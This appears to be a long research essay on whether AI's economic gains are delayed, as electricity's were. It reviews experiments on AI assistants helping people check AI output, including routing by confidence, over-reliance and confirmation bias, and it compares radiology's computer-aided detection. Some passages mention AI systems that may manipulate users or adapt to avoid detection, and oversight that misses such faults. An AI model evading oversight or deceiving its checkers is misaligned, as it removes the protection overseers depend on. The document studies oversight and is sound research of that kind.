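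Triplett objected that the price of computing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity ever did, so computers should have spread on a different timetable. David replied that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, and the price of electric power by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. But he admitted that comparing six years with half a century was odd, so he looked at an equally early period in the history of electricity, 1892–1902. The price of power then fell by only 1.3 percent a year, which supports Triplett. David's better reply was that the speed of adoption had depended on owners redesigning their factories, which cheaper electricity did little to speed up.

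Even if David was right about computers, we cannot use the history of electricity to predict when a later technology will raise productivity. David lists four earlier "general purpose engines" (the watermill, the steam engine, the dynamo and the internal combustion engine), which are too few to estimate a typical delay with any confidence.

Those examples are also famous because they succeeded. David mentions the early promises that atomic power would be "too cheap to meter". In 1975, someone still waiting for this could have pointed out that the dynamo had taken forty years. Learning how often a long wait ends in a large gain also requires counting the technologies that people waited for in vain.

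The starting date is arbitrary too. If the payoff from computers arrived in 1995, it came 49 years after the unveiling of ENIAC, an early electronic computer (1946), 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor (1971), and 14 years after the IBM PC (1981). Counting the same delays from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI should pay off in 2071, 2046 or 2036. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 would make each date ten years earlier.

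David himself warned against such forecasts. He found that the share of computers in equipment services had grown by 26.4 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as the equivalent measure for electric motors between 1899 and 1914. But he thought such matches were probably coincidences. The history does support his more modest claim that small early effects do not rule out large later ones.

### Whether the lags have shortened

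Data on many technologies avoid some of these problems. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use later grew. Use typically grows quickly after a technology arrives and then settles into a steadier trend. A country where use is still rising steeply after it has levelled off elsewhere probably started later. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

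The lags seem to have shortened a great deal. In a 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and that lags began to shorten long before the digital age. But some of this shortening may come from the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 could not show a lag of more than about 30 years, because countries that had not adopted it by 2003 would be missing from the sample.

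*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the method to 31 technologies. It estimates average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. It measures the 56-year lag for solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, and the 37-year lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Inventors had built electric cars in the nineteenth century, and counting from then would make that lag far longer.

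These averages include many poor countries, so they overstate the wait for a wealthy company in a rich country. They are most useful for showing that a technology spreads fast when it can run on equipment people already have. The internet used existing telephone lines and computers, and a chatbot needs only a web browser.

Intensive use has not sped up as first use has, so a technology that arrives quickly may still take a long time to be used intensively. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. Using the same approach, Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, and that among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the newer ones. The gap has narrowed for mobile networks, but those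 data count the people within reach of a signal, not how they use it.

### How far generative AI has spread

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on when the survey was done and what it asked. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in late 2023, 3.7 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which raised it to about 18 percent. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest figure at 25.0 percent and reports that another 28.2 percent of businesses expect to use AI within six months.

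Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count different things. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from the company Ramp.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
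|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | An American business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A business in Ramp's records paid for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, around the end of 2025 | An executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | A respondent says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the difference comes from business size, because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) reports that nearly 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026. Willison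 also reports that an executive order has since required the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may affect the most recent answers.

Generative AI has spread among workers much faster than personal computers did. The economist Alan Krueger calculated from Census data that about 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and about 37 percent in 1989. By November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, about 41 percent used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The comparison somewhat favors AI, because an employer had to buy each computer, whereas a worker can open a chatbot on a computer they already have.

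Most of this use is light. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that people used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. Much of the spending is light too, since firms mostly pay for subscriptions, services and training, as Baslandze and colleagues found in their survey of finance chiefs.

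The effects have been correspondingly small. About nine in ten of the executives in the four-country survey said AI had not changed their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29 percent, or about seven minutes saved in a 40-hour week, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The same executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

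American national statistics show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity growth probably has older causes. They still think AI's effects will likely be large eventually.

### A delay or a small effect

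Wide but light use is what one would expect early in a long transition, but also if AI is useful for a few tasks and most people have already found them. Suppose employees at two firms use AI for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, or 4.5 percent of their time, and get 25 percent more done in those hours. Over the next ten years, one firm rebuilds its work around AI and the other carries on much as before.

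| | Share of hours with AI | Extra output in those hours | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms today | 4.5% | 25% | 1.1% |
| Firm that rebuilds, in ten years | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Firm that carries on, in ten years | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |

Today's figures do not distinguish the two firms. The national average may not distinguish them for some time, because beginners keep joining and lower the average hours of use even as experienced users increase theirs.

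Following the firms that adopted AI early would be more informative. The benefits should grow with each year of use if they are merely late, and level off if the effect is small. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier path. After two years, employment at these firms had fallen 6 percent relative to firms that had not adopted AI, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 percent, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. The effect was confined to firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers and was too small to show in national employment.

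An effect that grows among early adopters while national totals stay flat fits the idea of a delay. But the Danish result is about employment, and a firm that hires less may be getting more from each worker or may be shrinking. AI models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so the effect could have grown even if the firms had learned nothing.

Firms may gain more from AI over time because they learn to use it or because the models improve. Comparing firms that adopted AI in 2023 with firms that adopted it in 2026, while both use the same model, could separate these effects. If the earlier adopters gain more, and were not already better firms, then time and reorganisation matter. An employer could similarly test code reviewers by giving new and experienced users of an assistant code with the same planted faults. If the experienced users catch no more faults than the new ones,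 the employer has little reason to expect that waiting alone will improve results.

The executives' forecasts offer another test. Firms have recently adopted AI faster than they expected. The current Census figure is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, whereas in the first half of 2025 adoption matched their plans, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). If use has become heavy by the end of 2028 but productivity has still barely moved, the case for a small effect will be much stronger.

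### What governs adoption by overseers

Overseers may adopt AI more slowly than other workers, because their job is to take responsibility for decisions. David counts new regulatory frameworks among the things a new technology needs before it can transform an economy. Organisation also matters. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found in British data that good management practices were more closely tied to the use of AI than to the use of other technologies.

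Liability can discourage an overseer from using an assistant. Suppose an assistant flags a loan decision as unfair, the reviewer disagrees and approves it, and the applicant later wins in court. The warning is now evidence against the reviewer. A cautious employer may decide against installing the assistant, or may tell reviewers to act on every warning, which would raise the false alarm rate.

Liability can also force a profession to adopt new technology. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If good evidence showed that AI assistants catch faults reliably, a court could eventually reason the same way about an employer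 that refused to use one, but few employers have such evidence.

Procurement delays adoption mainly in public bodies and large institutions. A hospital may have to invite bids, check that a supplier can lawfully see patient records and test the product before anyone uses it. By the time it finishes, the supplier may have replaced the model. The hospital could buy a service that includes updates, but it would need to retest the product after each one.

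Professional rules often determine whether an AI assistant saves any time. If a rule requires two qualified people to examine each case, an employer can add an AI system as a third reader but cannot drop one of the people until the profession changes the rule. Until then, the assistant may help the team catch more problems, but it will not increase the number of cases the team can handle.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A related article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,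 training and authority.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to begin in August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses, including hiring and public benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

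Article 14 neither requires nor forbids AI assistance for the overseer. It should increase demand for AI assistants, since organisations that must provide oversight will look for ways to make it cheaper. But an organisation worried about proving compliance may prefer a person with a checklist to a second AI system whose reliability it would also have to defend.

These constraints apply least to the companies that develop frontier AI. The Act does not list software development as a high-risk use, so Article 14 does not generally govern how a company reviews code that its own agents write. A company can also assign one of its models to review that code without inviting bids or waiting for a professional body. Anthropic and OpenAI already run automated reviewers on nearly all their internal code changes, so that kind of oversight is already in wide use there. But both companies could still be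 at the stage of the Taftville mill, where a new motor turned the old shafts, if their human reviewers work much as they did before.

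## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI output

According to premise 3, the obstacles that delayed the gains from computers will also delay the gains from AI help for overseers. Economists had to infer those obstacles from company accounts and national statistics. Oversight is easier to study, because researchers can give people AI output with known faults, let some use an AI assistant, and compare how many faults each group finds.

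### Better than people, but not better than the AI

The best-known early experiments came from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in short summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. People working alone found 27 percent of the hidden flaws, while people who also saw eight critiques written by a model found 45 percent and took little extra time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers used a critic model to review AI-written code. Their reviews were more thorough than those of programmers without the critic, but no more thorough than the critic's own. They rejected some of the critic's comments, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's.

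Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The programmers and the critic achieved a limited form of it, because together they balanced thoroughness against invented bugs better than the critic did alone. Most teams do not achieve even that. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so an average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people without it. But the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

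The second result is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, their 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, had produced similar averages. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the teams in that analysis did better than their stronger member by 0.46 when that was the person, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. So as AI systems become better than people at checking, people become more likely to make the result worse.

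Whether this matters depends on why the person is there. If an employer only wants accurate verdicts, it can drop the person whenever the AI does better alone. But people oversee AI partly because nobody can be sure that its verdicts are trustworthy, so an improvement over unaided people is still useful, provided they aren't just repeating what the AI tells them. A person who copies every verdict becomes more accurate as the AI does, but offers no protection against its mistakes. The most informative measure for oversight is therefore people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

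### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues distinguished assistance from routing and tested both with an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than the people working with it. People recruited online rated 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

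The AI split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, and reasoned to a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict. If 33 attempts were usable and 20 of them ended in a verdict of "accurate", the confidence was 20 ÷ 33, or about 0.61.

Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise took a majority vote of the human raters. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6 percent (84.7 percent in the paper's appendix). Dividing the cases between them raised accuracy to 89.3 percent. One can work out the gain from the cases that went to people:

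gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Raters received 280 sentences, or 14.6 percent of the total. They were right on 71.3 percent of these and the AI on 60.5 percent, so using their answers raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

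### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

Next, the researchers varied what the assistant showed. One group of raters had no help, another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Other groups saw combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. A final group saw a short debate in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people.

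The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. I calculated the 45 percent from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

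Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. In the second case they relied on it too much, because many would have reached the right answer without help. Raters who saw only the evidence had to draw their own conclusions. The evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because quotations can be useful even if the AI has misinterpreted them. The debate did not mislead raters either, but it did not help them when the AI was right. Many may have ignored it because it was so long.

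The advantage of showing evidence alone depends on which cases people receive. If raters reacted the same way to all sentences, showing the verdict would work better once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. But routing already leaves most of those cases to the AI and sends people the ones where its verdict is least reliable. An assistant that works well in a general test may therefore be the wrong one for a team that sees only difficult cases.

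The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the same unassisted group, and only showing evidence produced a significant overall improvement (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would look this helpful by luck.

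Every form of assistance also made raters slower, presumably because they had more to read, so each person could check fewer cases per hour. Raters still relied too heavily on the AI when they were paid for accuracy. Its reasoning and verdict misled them even when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right.

In a follow-up experiment, more people rated each difficult sentence with the help of evidence, and their majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time. Using the AI's answers where it was confident and these assisted raters' answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent. This is the clearest case of complementarity in a realistic oversight task. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

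### When raters had more practice

A later round of experiments with the same pool of raters suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Unaided raters judged 74.1 percent of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3 percent. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent.

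Practice therefore added 6.8 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points that evidence added for less practised raters. Evidence added almost nothing for more practised raters, so practice and evidence look like substitutes rather than complements.

The opposite happened with computers in large firms, where the measured gains grew over five to seven years. The result also fits poorly with premise 3, which implies that assistance should become more valuable as people adapt to it. But the raters had mostly practised checking facts, and nobody had taught them when to believe the assistant. A course on the assistant's typical mistakes might have made it more useful. The people who kept returning may also have been better raters to begin with, in which case practice explains less of the change.

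### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well, because anyone can look up a quotation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, again including Jain, ran a broader test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. More than 420 people, recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific and not chosen for expertise, answered the questions.

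The researchers excluded one set of factual questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3 percent of them right, leaving little room for improvement. They used 40 percent of the remaining questions to tune the routing and tested it on the other 952. On these, the AI alone scored 68.9 percent, a majority vote of people scored 49.9 percent, and the best combination scored 69.3 percent. The combination beat the AI by about four questions, and the study was far too small to tell whether such a small effect was real.

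The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 percent of questions. Perfect routing would thus have scored about 78 percent, and routing by confidence achieved roughly a twentieth of the available gain. Routing by confidence did badly because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Such routing would not reliably send people the cases that most need an overseer.

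The 8.9 percent is itself low. The AI was wrong on 31.1 percent of the test questions and people were right on 49.9 percent, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right where the AI was wrong on about 15.5 percent of questions (0.311 × 0.499). People were right on roughly 29 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 60 percent of those it got right. Much of this overlap in mistakes arises because some questions were hard for everyone, but it still makes people's overall accuracy a poor guide to how many of an AI's mistakes they will catch.

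*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) generalizes this point by showing mathematically that whether a team can outperform each of its members depends on both how accurate they are and how their errors are related. Current models did not meet the necessary conditions on a range of forecasting tasks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

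### Copying right answers and missing wrong ones

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent, so people beat it by less than one question on the 122-question test.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Given how often the AI was right, the 17.4-point rise accounts for about two thirds of the overall improvement. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

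The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study. When the AI was wrong, people did no worse than before, whereas fact-checkers who saw a verdict and reasoning did much worse. The results do show that the assistant mostly helped people find answers it already had. That may be useful in an exam, but an overseer needs to notice when the assistant's answer is wrong.

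The other method broke each question into about nine smaller ones and had people answer the ones the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on one set of factual questions. On the deception questions, though, it got every answer wrong. There were only about 30 of these questions at most, so the exact score means little. The method failed because the AI wrote smaller questions about the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

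Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The deception result suggests that, for this to work, someone must check that the parts together cover the original question. If the AI both divides up the work and decides which parts a person sees, it can leave out the most important part, even without any intention to deceive.

### Looking for confirmation

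Asking people to examine an AI's answer more carefully may not help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and his co-authors thought cross-examining the model had contributed to this.

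In the new analysis, people did best on the factual knowledge questions when they had not questioned the model at all. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns when people got the right answer and 5.6 when they did not. Many people may therefore have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

Copying the AI's answers only when unsure can look like good oversight. Suppose a person is certain of the answers to 30 percent of the questions, and the AI gets 70 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person then scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79 percent. That beats the AI, but the person has not found any errors by examining its reasoning, and the advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the person knows.

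Conversation length is not conclusive evidence of this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from the other task, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Even so, the reanalysis shows that a team can do better than either member alone without anyone scrutinising the AI's answers.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people on questions most of them would not be able to answer unaided. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69 percent of the time, which was significantly lower. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73 percent, not significantly different from the model. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both arguments did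 improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, they chose between two answers and said how confident they were. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

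The list did not improve accuracy. People who had it were right 73 percent of the time and people without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research (48 × 20 minutes) and was slightly less accurate than someone who had immediately accepted every GPT-4 answer. Experts judged that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39 percent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

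The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some increase is reasonable when people find no problem, because that is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose research casts doubt on 40 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident in an answer should rise to about 83 percent after finding no problem and drop to about 27 percent after finding one. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60 percent, but in the experiment it rose.

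Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, is a plausible reason. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. One noted that "more often than not, AI is correct", which was true but didn't help identify the cases where it was wrong. Their research did help a little, since people moved less strongly towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong than when they were right.

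### Experts and longer use

Most of these participants lacked a professional overseer's expertise, and experts may behave differently. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI system that judged teaching videos, and experts then checked the output. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct output. This gives a d′ (the signal detection measure of sensitivity) of about 1.1, a fairly weak ability to tell correct output from faulty.

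The experts rarely relied too much on the AI. They revised 21 percent of their ratings after seeing output with a planted error and 17 percent after seeing correct output, and most of the revisions prompted by errors did not follow the AI's mistake. But an assistant that rarely changes experts' minds can't help them much when it is right. Training might therefore need to make crowd workers more sceptical of the AI and experts less sceptical.

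*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and describes a few exceptions. In one, chess players who received feedback from an AI either improved or stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it. In another, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they knew it made mistakes. Neither study measured whether people got better at catching an AI's errors.

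People can also check an AI less as they come to trust it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents reported that further checks seemed less worthwhile after repeated successes, and that they focused on finishing the task when short of time. They also described staying active in a conversation with an AI without really thinking about its content. These are self-reports. Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, but it is a bad habit if the remaining faults are rare but serious.

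*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Baum, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary oversight work. It used weekly meetings, workshops and questionnaires to follow eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. It examined which aspects of the work a better interface could improve, so it can help an employer design the job, but it did not test whether the tutors caught more errors in the third month than in the first.

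### What a single session can show about a delay

People in these experiments gain a fair amount on average in their first session with assistance, and Saunders and colleagues found such a gain as early as 2022. This rules out the version of premise 3 in which assistance is useless until an organisation has rebuilt its work around it. An organisation whose reviewers currently work without help could probably benefit within weeks.

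The eventual gain could be larger than the experiments suggest, because the experiments leave out most of the complements a permanent team could build. Participants usually had a short tutorial, no practice on the assistant's known mistakes and no say in how the work was organised. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowd workers also benefited less from AI than other participants did. The assistants tested are now out of date, though the systems that people have to oversee have also improved.

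Other features of the experiments probably make assistance look better than it would be at work. Researchers need to know the right answers, so they choose questions that someone can answer, whereas an overseer may face code or research that no available expert can judge with certainty. Faults are also much rarer in most workplaces, so a reviewer may find it harder to stay alert.

The largest difference is that hardly any of the AI systems were trying to deceive the people checking them. Saunders and colleagues used some summaries in which people had deliberately hidden flaws, and Xu and colleagues included recorded examples of deception, but neither GPT-4 nor the fact-checking assistant had any reason to mislead its user. A harder test would use an AI that adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. *LLM Wardens* (2026) takes a step towards this by having a person talk to an AI that may be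 trying to manipulate them, while a second AI follows the conversation and can send the person private warnings.

There is little evidence from real use about which of these biases is larger. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using formal methods from scalable oversight research in production. Anthropic and OpenAI do use automated code review, a simpler kind of assistance, but they have published little about how many faults their reviewers miss.

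The experiments support a different worry from the one in premise 3. People already gain from assistance, but much of the gain comes from accepting correct suggestions, and they improve much less when the AI is wrong. Waiting may not fix this, since in the fact-checking study the best assistant had stopped helping by the time raters were more practised. A team that found the right display for its reviewers might have to look for a new one whenever the reviewers improved or their employer replaced the model. Each search might take only weeks, but the investment would never be complete.

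A six-month trial could show whether the benefit is late or just small. An employer could divide reviewers into four groups, giving one the assistant, one a training course with practice cases, one both and one neither. Each month, it would plant faults in the work they review, including some the assistant is known to miss. If the benefit is late because complements are missing, the group with both should pull steadily ahead, by more than the separate effects of the assistant and the course combined. If the assistant and the course are substitutes, the group with only the course should catch up. If reviewers are mostly copying the assistant, the groups that have it should do well on the faults it flags and no better than the others on the faults it misses.

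## Radiology, auditing and grading: people who already check with computer help

Radiologists look for disease in scans, auditors look for errors in accounts, and teachers look for mistakes in students' work. All three have had help from computers for decades, and in radiology researchers have measured the effect on hundreds of thousands of cases. These professions are a closer comparison for AI-assisted oversight than office computing, because their work is to judge whether something is wrong. Software that circles a suspicious spot on a scan does much the same job as an AI system that leaves a warning on a code change, and in both cases a person has to decide whether to believe it.

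Breast screening also lets researchers find out later what radiologists missed, which is impossible in most oversight work. If a woman has a clear mammogram (a breast X-ray) and her doctor diagnoses cancer a year later, a cancer registry records the diagnosis and researchers can count the mammogram as a miss. They can then calculate the catch rate, called sensitivity in medical papers, and the false alarm rate, which is 100 percent minus specificity. Screening finds only about five cancers per thousand women, so cancers are as rare in screening as faults are in many workplaces.

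### Mammography software that spread before it worked

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether any needed a closer look. In 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

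In 2007 Joshua Fenton and his co-authors published a study of 43 American clinics, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. There, the false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 12.8 percent, and doctors performed about 20 percent more biopsies per mammogram. The catch rate rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so that rise could be due to chance. Even taking the rise as real, d′ (the signal detection measure of how well radiologists tell cancer from non-cancer) hardly changed, going from 2.15 to 2.13. The software may simply have made radiologists more willing to raise the alarm.

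But in 2008 a group led by Gromet concluded that CAD raised the catch rate of a radiologist working alone, with only a small increase in the number of women called back for tests, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The radiologists in Fenton's study had used CAD for only 18 months on average, so they may still have been learning to use it.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested that possibility by comparing about 496,000 mammograms radiologists read with CAD and 130,000 they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The catch rate was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without, and the false alarm rate was 8.4 percent with CAD and 8.6 percent without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so any learning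 curve either lasted longer than a year or didn't improve accuracy.

The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had a lower catch rate with it, at 83.3 percent against 89.6 percent. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and most of those radiologists rarely worked without CAD. But an earlier study offers a plausible explanation, having found that radiologists were more likely to dismiss a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

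The rarity of cancer also worked against CAD. On the most optimistic estimate, for every thousand women, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so a radiologist who had correctly dismissed 3,000 marks would have good reason to dismiss the next one.

Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD by then. Highly trained people used it widely, yet after a decade there was little sign that it made them more accurate. CAD never produced the delayed gains that electric motors did, though in 2008 an enthusiast could have cited those motors as a reason for patience.

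### One reader for most scans

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned half of its 105,934 women to screening with an AI system called Transpara and the other half to the usual two readers without AI.

Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the about 7 percent that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before switching on the AI's marks. They were also supposed to call back every woman in the riskiest 1 percent or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39 percent of these women, so they did not simply follow the software.

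*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. The trial's latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

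| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This rules out a 20 percent increase, the trial's preset limit, but does not show a reduction.

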